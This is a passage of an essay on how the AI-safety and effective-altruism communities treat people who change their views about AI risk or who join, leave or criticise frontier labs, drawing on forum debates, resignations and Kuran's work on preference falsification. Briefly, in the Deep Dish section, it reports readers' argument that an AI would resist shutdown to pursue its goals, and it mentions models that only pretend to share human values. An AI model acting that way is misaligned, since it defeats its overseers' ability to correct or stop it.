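Barnett's history makes it unusually easy to compare reactions to his opinions with reactions to his work, because his opinions changed much less than his job did. For years he told effective altruists that they were exaggerating the danger of AI and should not slow it down. During that time a leading safety funder supported the institute where he worked, and his comments helped him earn more than 4,000 points of "karma", the Forum's measure of other users' approval. He was called a traitor after he co-founded Mechanize. One critic compared the distinction to the way a society can let philosophers argue that life is not worth living and still arrest murderers.

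The complaint about broken trust was partly separate from this. It was most accurate about Besiroglu, though nobody found a broken promise or a copied dataset, which would have made it much stronger. The complaint also made the anger more personal. Fortune names several other start-ups that want to replace human workers, and economists have criticised them too, but nobody can call their founders traitors to AI safety if they never belonged to it. Given the experiments on deserters and defectors, one would expect this difference, and would also expect the harshest words to come from someone as hostile to the labs as Elmore.

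Sevilla, who had changed his mind but kept his job, got milder treatment than the founders. He had to defend his motives to strangers, but he remained director and his institute's funding grew. The greater risk to people who merely doubt is that employers will follow some critics' advice to hire for "value alignment", or shared values, and turn away sceptical applicants because of what the three founders did.

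The founders' documented losses are insults, some downvotes, accusations that people repeated after Barnett had denied them, and a few readers who no longer wanted to engage with their work. There is no report that any of them lost income or housing, and the Google deal probably made them rich. They may have lost friends, since Barnett and Besiroglu had worked for years among people who thought their new company endangered the world, but friends who stopped talking to them would not have posted about it on a forum.

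## What happens to people who become sceptics but do not join the industry?

The founders of Mechanize could be criticised for their company as well as their opinion. When someone stops fearing AI but does not join the industry, any hostility he meets must be about his opinion or his decision to voice it. Several people have announced such a change of mind, and their accounts contain plenty of argument but mention almost no losses. The critics who report losing the most are two researchers who remained concerned about AI risk but objected to how their colleagues studied it.

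### Two readers of David Deutsch

The blogger behind Deep Dish began to worry about AI around 2016, when he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how a machine much smarter than people might destroy them. He never worked on the problem. He thought he had little to contribute and was glad that technically gifted people were dealing with it. In 2025 he published *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer*. "Doomer" is a half-joking word for someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

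He gave three reasons, two of them drawn largely from the physicist David Deutsch. The first was that language models lack two things a general intelligence would need: agency and the ability to invent new explanations instead of recombining old ones. He connected agency with staying alive, since an amoeba acts because it will fall apart if it doesn't, while a chatbot loses nothing by being wrong. His second reason was that the ability to invent explanations is all or nothing. A mind that has it can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, so no machine could be as far above us as we are above insects. Finally, he doubted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He expected a mind that could criticise and improve its explanations to improve its moral beliefs too. AI agents have become much more capable since 2025, which weakens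 his first reason but not the other two, because those concern any future general intelligence.

Hundreds of people replied on Reddit, Substack, Twitter and elsewhere. He called the replies mostly very good and answered eight objections in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. Several readers told him that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it still exists. Others pointed out that dictators are also open to reason in principle but are still dangerous. After discussing the essay on a podcast, he accepted that an AI able to think much faster than people would have a large advantage. He ended up slightly closer to the doomers than he was before writing the essay.

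One reader suggested that sceptics form an alliance of convenience with the doomers while there was still time, since even the milder dangers of AI were serious. The author answered that he wouldn't lie about his beliefs for a cause, and that the Covid pandemic had shown how badly such tactics turn out. A sceptic might find it harder to refuse if the suggestion came from his manager rather than a stranger on Substack.

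He chose which comments to highlight, so he may have received more abuse than he mentions. But he reports no loss, and it is hard to see what he could have lost, since he had followed AI safety as an observer and his blog covers many other subjects.

Sarah Constantin, whose 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* he credits with getting him interested in agency, has moved the other way. In *Rethinking AI*, she says she no longer stands by that essay as written, because she now expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later. She still isn't worried on an emotional level and mostly sympathises more with AI developers than with activists who want regulation, so she is hard to count as either a leaver or a returner.

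A contributor to the EA Forum described a stronger attachment. For about a decade this writer had considered AI the greatest threat to humanity, having taken over the view of rationalists and effective altruists "almost by default". Deutsch's work changed the writer's mind as well. The post added an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper: nobody can predict the content of a discovery without already having made it, so detailed forecasts of AI progress are no better than prophecy. (The argument proves less than the writer wanted, because people can sensibly expect a field to advance without knowing what it will discover.)

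The replies were friendly. Yarrow, another Forum user, called the post excellent and objected strongly to only one passage, which suggested that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, recommended regulation for cynical reasons. The writer agreed, remembered having sincerely held the same fears, and added corrections to the post. Another commenter complained that a language model had obviously helped with the prose, which started a long exchange. The nearest thing to an apostate in the discussion was a philosopher who had left Deutsch's circle, not AI safety. The philosopher had helped Deutsch with one of his books and now publishes criticism of him.

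Yarrow already doubted the usual case for AI risk, so this warmth is weak evidence of how believers felt. The writer also had another community to join. The followers of Popper and Deutsch, who call themselves critical rationalists, have their own discussion groups, and one of the writer's friends had founded an institute for them. Ebaugh's work on role exit suggests that leaving is easier for someone who has already found a new circle. The new circle may not be more open-minded, since the writer says that most of its members agree with Deutsch on the major points.

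### A smaller risk and a short discussion

In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Nathan Young (2025) told LessWrong readers that his estimate of the chance of catastrophe had fallen from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. He called these figures "vibes" and said he had written the post in half an hour. He still thought AI was probably a very serious issue that should be studied, but not necessarily one that called for slowing development in the next two years.

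His reasons were mostly about timing, economics and politics rather than the nature of minds. He and a colleague had combined several forecasts of when AI would match people. The median was 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2045, so governments might have time to act. Revenue from AI was spreading across many companies, so any one of them was less likely to become too powerful to control. The public was also coming to dislike AI and would probably support restrictions. Against these reasons, he listed rivalry between the United States and China, and the possibility that humanity would get only one chance to handle the technology well.

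A few hours later the post had six points and five comments, one of them Young's own. One reader asked what he expected to happen in the futures without a catastrophe. Another doubted that the cost of data centres would hold AI back, and a third expected sudden breakthroughs in the underlying methods. Nobody questioned his motives or asked him to reconsider his place in the community. The first response was mild interest, though more people may have commented later.

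People may have reacted calmly because Young was revising an estimate more than giving up a commitment. Rationalists commonly state their beliefs as probabilities and expect to revise them, so a fall from 5% to 1% can look routine. A post headed "I was wrong to devote my life to this" might upset people more, even if the writer's estimate had changed by the same amount.

Another LessWrong user announced that they had moved away more generally from believing that AI threatens human survival. The user now thought that human values are simpler than most people on the site suppose, so training would be unlikely to produce a model that merely pretends to share them. The user also expected companies to spend heavily on keeping AI under control, because they can't sell a system that doesn't do what customers want. Other members can dispute these technical and economic claims on their merits, and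 the user presented them to the people most likely to do so.

### Doubters who stayed in the field

Professional researchers have more to lose than bloggers, but some have expressed doubts and carried on working. The Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest for readers who followed safety research closely, summarised conversations with four researchers who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". The four, who included the newsletter's writer, found the traditional arguments for AI risk relatively unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities unlikely.

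These four had not concluded that the work was pointless. Someone can think a problem will probably be solved and still want to help solve it. Their example shows that a safety researcher can publicly reject the best-known arguments, which is a good deal of freedom, but not how colleagues would treat someone who thought the whole field unnecessary.

Like Jaime Sevilla, Matthew Barnett voiced his doubts while working at Epoch AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he told effective altruists that he spent significant time disputing arguments for AI risk.

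### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer had been an unusually committed effective altruist. In *The good delusion* (2022), the journalist Linda Kinstler describes how Cremer discovered the movement through a friend, pledged a tenth of her income to good causes for life and became a public face of the movement in Germany. She later joined the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford, and worked on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Her co-author, Luke Kemp, worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

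Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised how their own field reached its conclusions. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field and mixed moral hopes for a future of advanced technology into the analysis of risk. They wanted researchers to separate the two, learn from the wider literature on risk assessment, recruit people with more varied views and make policy recommendations more democratic. They also complained that the field seldom took seriously the idea of stopping a dangerous technology, which suggests they were still worried. When readers asked whether anyone should work on existential risk, Cremer answered that of course they should.

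She described the paper's reception in a Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutes, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many judged it fairly and improved it, but others accused her and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship.

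Some reviewers tried to stop publication. Cremer wrote that they were often senior scholars, who told her and Kemp privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them money from funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she added that some effective altruists feared her and Kemp's institutes might disappear.

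Nobody in the discussion disproved this account, but it comes from one side. Cremer chose to protect the privacy of the people involved, so they never gave their own version. Outsiders can't tell whether a mentor cut her off for dissenting or whether the relationship broke down after months of quarrelling over drafts. One critic of the paper asked what "tried to prevent" meant, and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw funding. The answer matters because a senior scholar whose job includes telling a junior colleague that a paper isn't ready would abuse that role by threatening her next post.

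Readers also had substantial objections to the paper. Several thought it covered too many subjects too quickly. One complained that it misrepresented Bostrom's work by implying that he recommended mass surveillance for the world as it is. Bostrom had asked what might be necessary if technology made the destruction of civilisation extremely likely, and had discussed the dangers of mass surveillance at length. Cremer replied that what mattered was how policymakers would read Bostrom. If reviewers raised similar points before publication, some of the resistance would have been ordinary academic criticism, even if it was unpleasant to receive.

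It later emerged that Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the far future), had worked on an early draft. Some readers wondered whether that explained the hostility. Cremer, who posts on the Forum as CarlaZoeC, answered that the people who discouraged publication knew nothing of Torres's part in the early draft, and that the paper was entirely different by then.

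### What the funders said

Funders quickly contradicted the warnings. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, replied that he was sorry the authors had needed to worry about money. He offered to fund or otherwise help with serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, gave his email address, and said he would try to consider suggestions by the end of January. A grantmaker wrote that the paper wouldn't count against the authors or their institutes in his decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had predicted trouble had not been speaking for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also wanted to pay for critiques.

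Cremer largely accepted these assurances. She said the senior scholars had never given her convincing evidence for their fears, and that her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. But she didn't think this settled the matter, because people with influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs had believed that the funder would retaliate and had acted on that belief. Even if Open Philanthropy behaved well, researchers further down could harm critics on its supposed behalf.

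This seems to me the most useful thing anyone said in the dispute.

A professor who wrongly fears a funder's reaction can still talk a student out of publishing, or choose a different collaborator. Reassurance after publication comes too late for a critic who has already given up.

The same discussion showed why a cautious researcher might not feel safe even after reading MacAskill's offer. The critic who had asked about threats argued that funders should eventually stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, and sooner if those arguments do harm. Another user replied that funding should never depend on agreeing with the funder. A third thought this went too far, since an animal rights charity can reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals. Most grantmakers would say they reward good criticism and turn down bad criticism, but the people who judge it usually hold the view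 under attack, and an applicant can't know their verdict in advance.

After the paper came out, Cremer said effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her, and she hoped her example would encourage others. But one commenter answered her with an invented story about a charity whose new researcher turns out to be a "wild activist" incapable of original work, then asked her how accurate it was. Another user called this an attempt at character assassination.

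In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for changes to how the movement was run, such as protection for whistleblowers, disclosure of conflicts of interest and wider control over grants. According to CarlaZoeC, he said he was busy and would forward her list to his team, and she never heard from them again. An hour with the movement's best-known leader suggests that the community wasn't shunning her, but the meeting produced none of the changes she had asked for.

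Cremer also received about a dozen private messages from effective altruists who thanked her or admitted that they had been afraid to speak. One correspondent, whom she quotes in Vox, claimed to have criticised the system and been marked as a troublemaker who should not receive funding. That would be a penalty for dissent, but the message is anonymous and gives no checkable details. Disenchanted members told Kinstler that they also feared retaliation, and a spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism denied that such fears had any basis.

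### Whose money was at risk?

Dependence on the field's money partly explains why these receptions differ. Deep Dish's author needed nothing from safety funders, and neither the Forum writer nor Young mentions depending on them. Academic critics can also do without that money. On a podcast, Haimes and Thorstad discuss reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis, roughly that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people. Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, so he presumably doesn't need the hypothesis's believers to pay his salary. By contrast, Kinstler reports that Open Philanthropy had given Cremer's institute $7.6 million since 2017.

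But dependence alone can't explain this, because Sevilla's institute also relied on safety grants and its funding grew after he became a sceptic. It matters more whose money a critic appears to endanger. When a blogger changes his mind, nobody else's grant is at risk. Cremer and Kemp's reviewers feared that one paper could cost a whole institute its income, so even colleagues who agreed with it had a reason to want it stopped. The reviewers objected to publication because they thought it would hurt them, and they might have objected just as strongly to a paper that made the funders look foolish without mentioning AI.

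*Democratising Risk* also challenged the work of prominent living scholars, some of whom the two researchers' colleagues knew well, and the accompanying post called for breaking up the big funding bodies. Deep Dish disputed a theory without attacking its supporters' jobs or reputations. Cremer noticed that the reviewers who complained about rigour, or said the paper wasn't "loving enough", were effective altruists whom it had upset. She suspected that their real concern was friendship and membership. She also thought that identifying with effective altruism was the best predictor of a hostile review, though this was her impression of about 20 reviewers, not a measurement.

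A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible would be in a more awkward position than anyone described here. He would be telling donors that his colleagues' work wasn't worth funding, which threatens their salaries more directly than calling for better methods does. The four researchers in the Alignment Newsletter avoided this problem because they still thought safety research was worth doing. A sceptic at a charity that exists only to prevent an AI catastrophe could not reassure his colleagues in that way.

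## What does it cost to join a frontier lab, or to break with those who do?

People who agree that AI could kill everyone also fall out with one another, usually over the frontier labs. Some take jobs there in the hope of making the technology safer. Others think nobody who fears AI should work for a company that builds it, and a few have cut off friends who do. People can lose friends by joining a lab or by breaking with those who join, without changing their minds about the danger, so these cases help separate what people lose for their beliefs from what they lose for their actions.

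### The case for stigma

One EA Forum writer asked why they kept meeting capabilities researchers in effective altruist circles. The writer thought most people there saw capabilities research as about the worst thing anyone could legally do, yet nobody seemed to treat the researchers differently. The writer asked why, if the movement gave people status for doing good, they didn't lose it for doing the opposite. The writer had become vegan under social pressure from people they admired, which gave them some reason to think that status changes behaviour.

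Several people replied that capabilities work teaches skills useful for later safety work, or that less careful people would fill the jobs if effective altruists refused them. The writer doubted that most people who planned to move on to safety work ever did, and nobody had figures. Four years later, a commenter who had defended the charitable approach conceded that the writer had been closer to the truth. But the commenter now thought both of them had skipped the harder question of whether anyone could tell safety research from capabilities research clearly enough to know whom to ostracise.

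In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people limit harmful things by treating them as evil. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most mental tasks.) He thought a backlash against AI would probably work faster than formal regulation, and in more countries. In a later discussion on LessWrong, he applied this to individuals. Campaigners can't take away an engineer's salary or shares, he wrote, but they can make the job less prestigious. He wanted to ostracise even the labs' safety staff, then welcome back those who blew the whistle on their employers.

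Some of the people who disagreed with Miller also thought the labs were doing something terrible. One wanted to call the work evil without denouncing the people who did it, because someone who has been denounced has little reason to change his mind gradually. Another would stigmatise people responsible for building dangerous AI, but not everyone associated with it. Miller answered that a decade of polite conversation had failed. One alignment researcher at OpenAI, the kind of person Miller hoped to shame into leaving, said he took the risks very seriously. But he objected to comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann and said the thread gave him no wish to talk to people who made them.

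### The case for staying on good terms

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made an influential case against hostility towards AI companies. He admitted that the existing arrangement looked odd, as if Greenpeace and Exxon belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. But he argued that a campaign of shame would mostly hurt the companies that responded to it, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the worry that criticism discourages the most careful companies and reckless ones build advanced AI first. Alexander added that safety researchers would lose the labs' funding and access to their newest models. They might also antagonise ordinary AI researchers, whom the safety field needs to recruit.

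This argument depends on the friendlier companies using their lead well. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US who called a founder of Mechanize a traitor, thinks Anthropic has already failed to do so. In 2026 she told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that the company had twice dropped safety commitments. Alexander's argument is also mainly about dealings between organisations, and a safety institute can share research with a lab even if its director declines to have dinner with the lab's engineers.

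*Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a 2023 Forum post, asked for restraint towards individuals too. Its writer had overheard someone at a party teasing a friend about working for a large AI organisation, and wanted to stop the joke from becoming a habit. They argued that strangers can't see all the reasons behind a career choice and that few people take unsolicited advice well. Many readers thought the post was defending capabilities researchers, so the writer added a correction saying it meant only people who work on safety at the labs.

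Most of those who replied still disagreed. They said that people affect the world mostly through their work, so a movement devoted to doing good could hardly ignore its members' jobs. One pointed out that the argument they were rejecting would also protect people who advertise cigarettes. It would also have discouraged anyone from questioning FTX's staff before the company collapsed. The harshest critic said he would respect capabilities researchers less and, unless they had a very good reason, did not want them to be members in good standing. He judged people even more harshly if they called such work safety. But he and several others also wanted critics to be considerate and to raise their concerns with the person directly.

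The post's writer had been "lambasted" at another party for saying "I work on AI", although the job was in technology for charitable giving. The writer who kept meeting capabilities researchers had complained of the opposite, that the community's norm of charity made it hard even to raise the subject. Both could be right, since people at one party may ignore a guest's job while people at another challenge it.

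### Honouring people who join and speak out

Some people fear extinction from AI and would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, but join a lab anyway to make it safer. In 2025 Bagiński and Buteau proposed that these people say publicly that they would prefer a ban, and that the community treat those who do as heroes and be deeply suspicious of those who join in silence. They argued that silence keeps outsiders from learning how many insiders are alarmed and gives cover to people who join for other reasons, such as money. They also asked influential employees to press their labs to allow such statements without retaliation, and to disclose any refusal publicly.

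Some lab employees accepted the invitation on LessWrong. One at OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it killing everyone seemed really bad, and that he had said this many times. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. He said he regularly told colleagues this with few social consequences, but didn't expect it to be as easy at other labs.

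A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and said he did not believe the problem was so hard that every other plan would fail. He also thought public statements would probably either go unnoticed or annoy senior colleagues, who might then see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less. He asked readers to consider that he might simply disagree before concluding that the lab had corrupted him.

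His answer shows why the proposal would be hard to apply fairly. The proposal was aimed only at people who privately favour a ban, but outsiders can't tell which silent employees favour one. If they distrust all of them, they will penalise some people for a sincere opinion. Another commenter predicted that such a norm would pressure people to make statements more extreme than their real views.

### The dispute in late 2026

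By autumn 2026, far more lab employees were speaking openly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million.

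In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) identified a more important difference: people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join the model-testing charity METR.

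Hubinger had done much of what Bagiński and Buteau asked for, but many critics wanted people like him to resign. In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wrote an open letter to researchers at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had spent years playing down the danger because he loved his work and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm. He asked for the same thing as Elmore, but presented the researchers as making a mistake he had made himself.

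Something like Miller's backlash had also begun. Lichtenberg cites a poll in which 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That supports Miller's view that a backlash can act quickly. But 77% of those polled were worried about electricity prices, and opposing data centres is very different from shunning people who work at AI labs. It remains unclear whether stigma has persuaded anyone to leave a lab.

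Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how mild the stigma could be for a popular safety researcher. Carlsmith had explained his reasons and doubts at length. Elmore responded with one word, "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. She told Shapira she was angry because other people were congratulating him. She hadn't expected the word to cause much trouble, but it provoked a strong reaction and led to magazine articles. Elmore seems to have attracted at least as much disapproval as Carlsmith did.

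### Holly Elmore's break with effective altruism

Elmore had been an effective altruist for years and in 2016 still thought it was good to put safety-minded people into OpenAI. She changed her mind after ChatGPT appeared. By then, she thought, the companies were in a race that their safety staff could not influence. In Elmore (2025), *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she told effective altruists at the labs to quit. The post scored 2 points on the Forum, while a reply from Owen Cotton-Barratt calling the advice overstated and probably harmful scored 52.

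Readers were more receptive to the worry behind it. A comment by Jason, which scored 41, suggested that people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement. He proposed that lab employees live on much less than they earn, keep enough friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them resign. These are practical ways to make leaving a lab easier, and they resemble Brennan's advice to rationalists about keeping work and social life apart.

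Later that year Elmore announced that she was leaving the Forum. She said she would not be friends with anyone who worked at an AI lab, though they could still contact her to leak information or get help leaving. She would avoid parties where she had to be nice to them. Other effective altruists could keep a personal relationship with her, but she would no longer defer to their positions or connections, and she planned to mute or block many of them elsewhere.

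One reader had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, and thought it unwise to write off people like him. Another cited a survey of Forum users in which 13% never wanted AGI built, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted one if a particular event or threshold occurred. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up in a safe American lab. Few members, then, shared the aims of a typical capabilities firm. But Elmore was complaining about members who feared the labs and stayed friendly with them anyway, and a survey about policy can't show how many people did that.

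Elmore posted follow-ups, which she said readers had "downvoted to hell". Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025) says that her protests had already strained some of her closest relationships in AI safety. In her *Quick takes*, she complained that people in the movement had also turned down her grant applications because they disliked protests. This is only her account, and the funders may have doubted that protests work.

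An earlier quarrel was about accuracy. In 2024, before a protest outside OpenAI, Elmore wrote that the company had changed its charter when it had only changed its usage policy. She corrected the mistake, but Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, still thought the final wording misled people about OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. He wanted effective altruists to find a way to prevent one person from making such decisions. Elmore took this as an accusation of lying, and she cried in a bathroom on the night of the protest. Another Forum user wrote to support her. Samin could have made the same complaint about conduct in any campaign, but it hurt more because he was an ally.

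Her break with Eliezer Yudkowsky is the most surprising, because he is among the people most convinced that AI will kill everyone. She puts the risk at 50% to 60%. She told Shapira that Yudkowsky had compared her attacks on lab employees to executing prisoners of war and said he feared what she would do with power in his movement. She describes the relationship as more or less over. People's tolerance for lab staff evidently depends on more than how much they fear AI.

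Elmore chose to give up friends at the labs, but the downvotes and, by her account, the refused grants were other people's decisions. She has also gained a new circle. She has moved from San Francisco to Washington, where PauseAI US helps voters talk to their representatives about AI, and she believes most of the public is on her side.

### Alarm that people keep to themselves

A commenter on Elmore's farewell thought social conformity and fear were the main reasons more people did not openly oppose working at the labs. Elmore had argued similarly in April that effective altruists kept quiet about the danger because they had signed confidentiality agreements, hoped to get a job at a lab, or did not want to upset friends there. Cotton-Barratt accepted that this might happen, but thought people who wanted jobs in AI policy were under more pressure than those who dealt with the labs. He added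 that lab experience can give a critic more authority.

Two former OpenAI employees gave similar accounts. Elmore wrote in her *Quick takes* that effective altruism had a "serious courage problem", in a post that scored 39. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two, agreed in a comment that scored 42. He said he had struggled with this himself, and that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. In the LessWrong discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's proposal, the other former employee recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly, which persisted for a time even though he hardly cared whether he stayed or left.

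These people hid their fear of AI, or were tempted to, while a doubter at a safety charity would be hiding a lack of fear. In each case the awkward opinion is the one that makes colleagues' work look wrong, so the same person's view might be awkward at both a lab and a charity. Elmore and Kokotajlo scored well on the Forum, so complaints about the labs could be popular there, even if people found them hard to make at work.

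An effective altruist without Elmore's public role also left, announcing on the Forum that they had quit every group chat with too many rationalists or effective altruists and broken off many friendships. They still regarded AI as a serious danger, and worried about rivalry with China and whether AI systems might suffer. But they had concluded that many people they once trusted mainly wanted money and power. They had met a woman on a dating app who thought AI was dangerous but wanted a job at Anthropic to secure her share of the future while she still could.

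The post drew little discussion. One person replied that most effective altruists don't work on AI and that nearly all of those doing direct work in other areas earn low salaries. The writer reported no punishment and felt better after leaving, with less tension and steadier hands. Leaving did have costs, but the writer imposed nearly all of them and seemed to think they were worth it.

### OpenAI's price for criticism

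The labs can also make leaving expensive, as OpenAI once did by contract. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. If they refused or broke the promise, they could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

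After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign the exit papers. Within days OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. It also released former employees from the clause unless the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

This exit cost was unusual because it applied to criticism, largely regardless of why someone left. Someone who resigned to look after a sick parent faced the same terms as someone who resigned in protest, and either could keep the shares by promising to stay quiet. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because employees couldn't know that it wouldn't. Nothing in the AI safety community has comparable legal force or, probably, puts as much money at stake. But no single person can withdraw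 the disapproval of a circle of friends, as the company could withdraw its threat with a letter.

It is less clear whether other labs use similar terms. Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic makes people sign the same kinds of contracts, but she offered no evidence. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), discusses interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A summary above the article says that companies may tie vested equity to a promise not to disparage them, but doesn't name the companies. Whatever Coxon and Benton signed did not stop them from criticising the industry within days or weeks of leaving Anthropic.

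### Who loses what

Safety researchers who join a lab seem to lose the least. Elmore and Miller would shun them, but many others see the job as a reasonable way to reduce the risk, and the new salary can make up for some lost goodwill. Capabilities researchers face wider disapproval, since even people who defend safety staff often think capabilities work does harm. But this disapproval is inconsistent. One person complains that capabilities researchers suffer no consequences, while others say they would never associate with them.

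Breaking with lab staff can do more damage to a person's social life than joining a lab, at least in the Bay Area, where many safety researchers have friends at the labs. A recruit loses only the minority of friends who object to the new job, while someone who refuses to meet lab employees loses every friend who works at a lab and makes it awkward for mutual friends to invite both sides. A volunteer in a town without an AI company might lose no friends by acting on the same principle.

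People who leave a lab because they fear AI give up the salary and perhaps some colleagues, but much of the safety community is glad to have them. Benton, for example, had a job waiting at METR. Critics of the labs have good reason to welcome them, and even Miller wanted to offer them a way back. Someone who leaves because he no longer believes in the danger gives up the same job but can't expect the same welcome.

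## Do these costs keep people from saying they have changed their minds?

A safety researcher who expects a cold reception for his doubts about AI risk can keep them to himself. If enough people do this, each of them will think he is almost alone. But people also stay quiet for other reasons, and they can misjudge what their colleagues think even when nobody is hiding anything.

### Hiding an opinion

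The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting what one thinks because of social pressure. Keeping quiet is a weaker form of self-protection. A researcher who no longer expects AI to cause extinction is censoring himself if he says nothing while colleagues discuss the risk over lunch. If he then writes a grant application about the urgency of preventing extinction, he is falsifying his view.

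In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran lost power, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argued that they were wrong because people who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak.

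In his model, people weigh reputation and integrity when deciding what to say. Their reputation depends on which side they support, since each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with the number of people who publicly support it. Integrity matters because people suffer more the further their words are from their beliefs. They ignore the effect of their words on the outcome, because one person's words hardly ever change it.

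When people wait for colleagues to speak first, a small event can have large effects. Suppose ten people at a safety organisation have all stopped believing in AI risk. Two of them would say so if one colleague did first. The third would wait for two colleagues, the fourth for three, and so on up to the tenth, who would wait for nine. Nobody speaks, and the organisation looks unanimous. Then one of the first two gets a job offer from a university and no longer minds what her colleagues think. She speaks up, the other one follows, and soon all ten have spoken. If the third person had waited for three colleagues instead of two, only two people would have spoken, yet the organisation would have looked the same to an outsider beforehand.

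If people in AI safety often misstate their views under social pressure (preference falsification), they would sound more worried under their own names than in anonymous surveys, especially if they depend on the community for work and friends. Mild doubters would hide their views more readily than convinced sceptics, because pretending would hurt their self-respect less.

For simplicity, Kuran assumed that everyone sides with one camp or the other. In AI safety, people can take many positions in between. Someone whose estimate of the danger has fallen from 50% to 2% can say 10%, which is still alarming enough to justify his job. This makes misrepresenting one's views easier to do and harder to detect than in revolutions like Iran's, where people had to support the Shah or oppose him.

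### Being wrong about the group

Pluralistic ignorance is a group's shared mistake about what its members think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review by the psychologist Dale Miller, describes an early example. In a survey around 1930, most white fraternity members at an American university said they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities. But they kept voting to exclude these students because each thought most of the others objected.

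Such mistakes can arise even when nobody lies. In a large group, people judge the rest by the members they notice, who are often the most extreme. At Vassar, a liberal American college, a 1972 study found that students thought their peers were more liberal than they were, because the most liberal students and teachers were the most vocal. In a vegetarian student residence, one very visible strict vegan led residents to overestimate how much their housemates cared about the rules.

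People in a small group may misread one another even though they can all see each other. When a lecturer asks whether there are any questions and no hands go up, each confused student knows that he kept his own hand down to avoid looking stupid, but assumes that the others did so because they understood. People also tend to overestimate how much others can see of their private feelings. A doubter may believe that his raised eyebrow made his scepticism obvious, and conclude from his colleagues' calm faces that they have no doubts.

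Preference falsification can produce pluralistic ignorance, because people who pretend to agree mislead one another. But finding that a group is mistaken about what its members think doesn't prove that anyone is pretending. To show that, researchers would have to compare what people say in private with what they say in public. Miller warns that psychologists have mostly found cases of pluralistic ignorance by chance and explained them afterwards, and can't yet predict which groups will develop it.

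### What alignment researchers thought of each other in 2024

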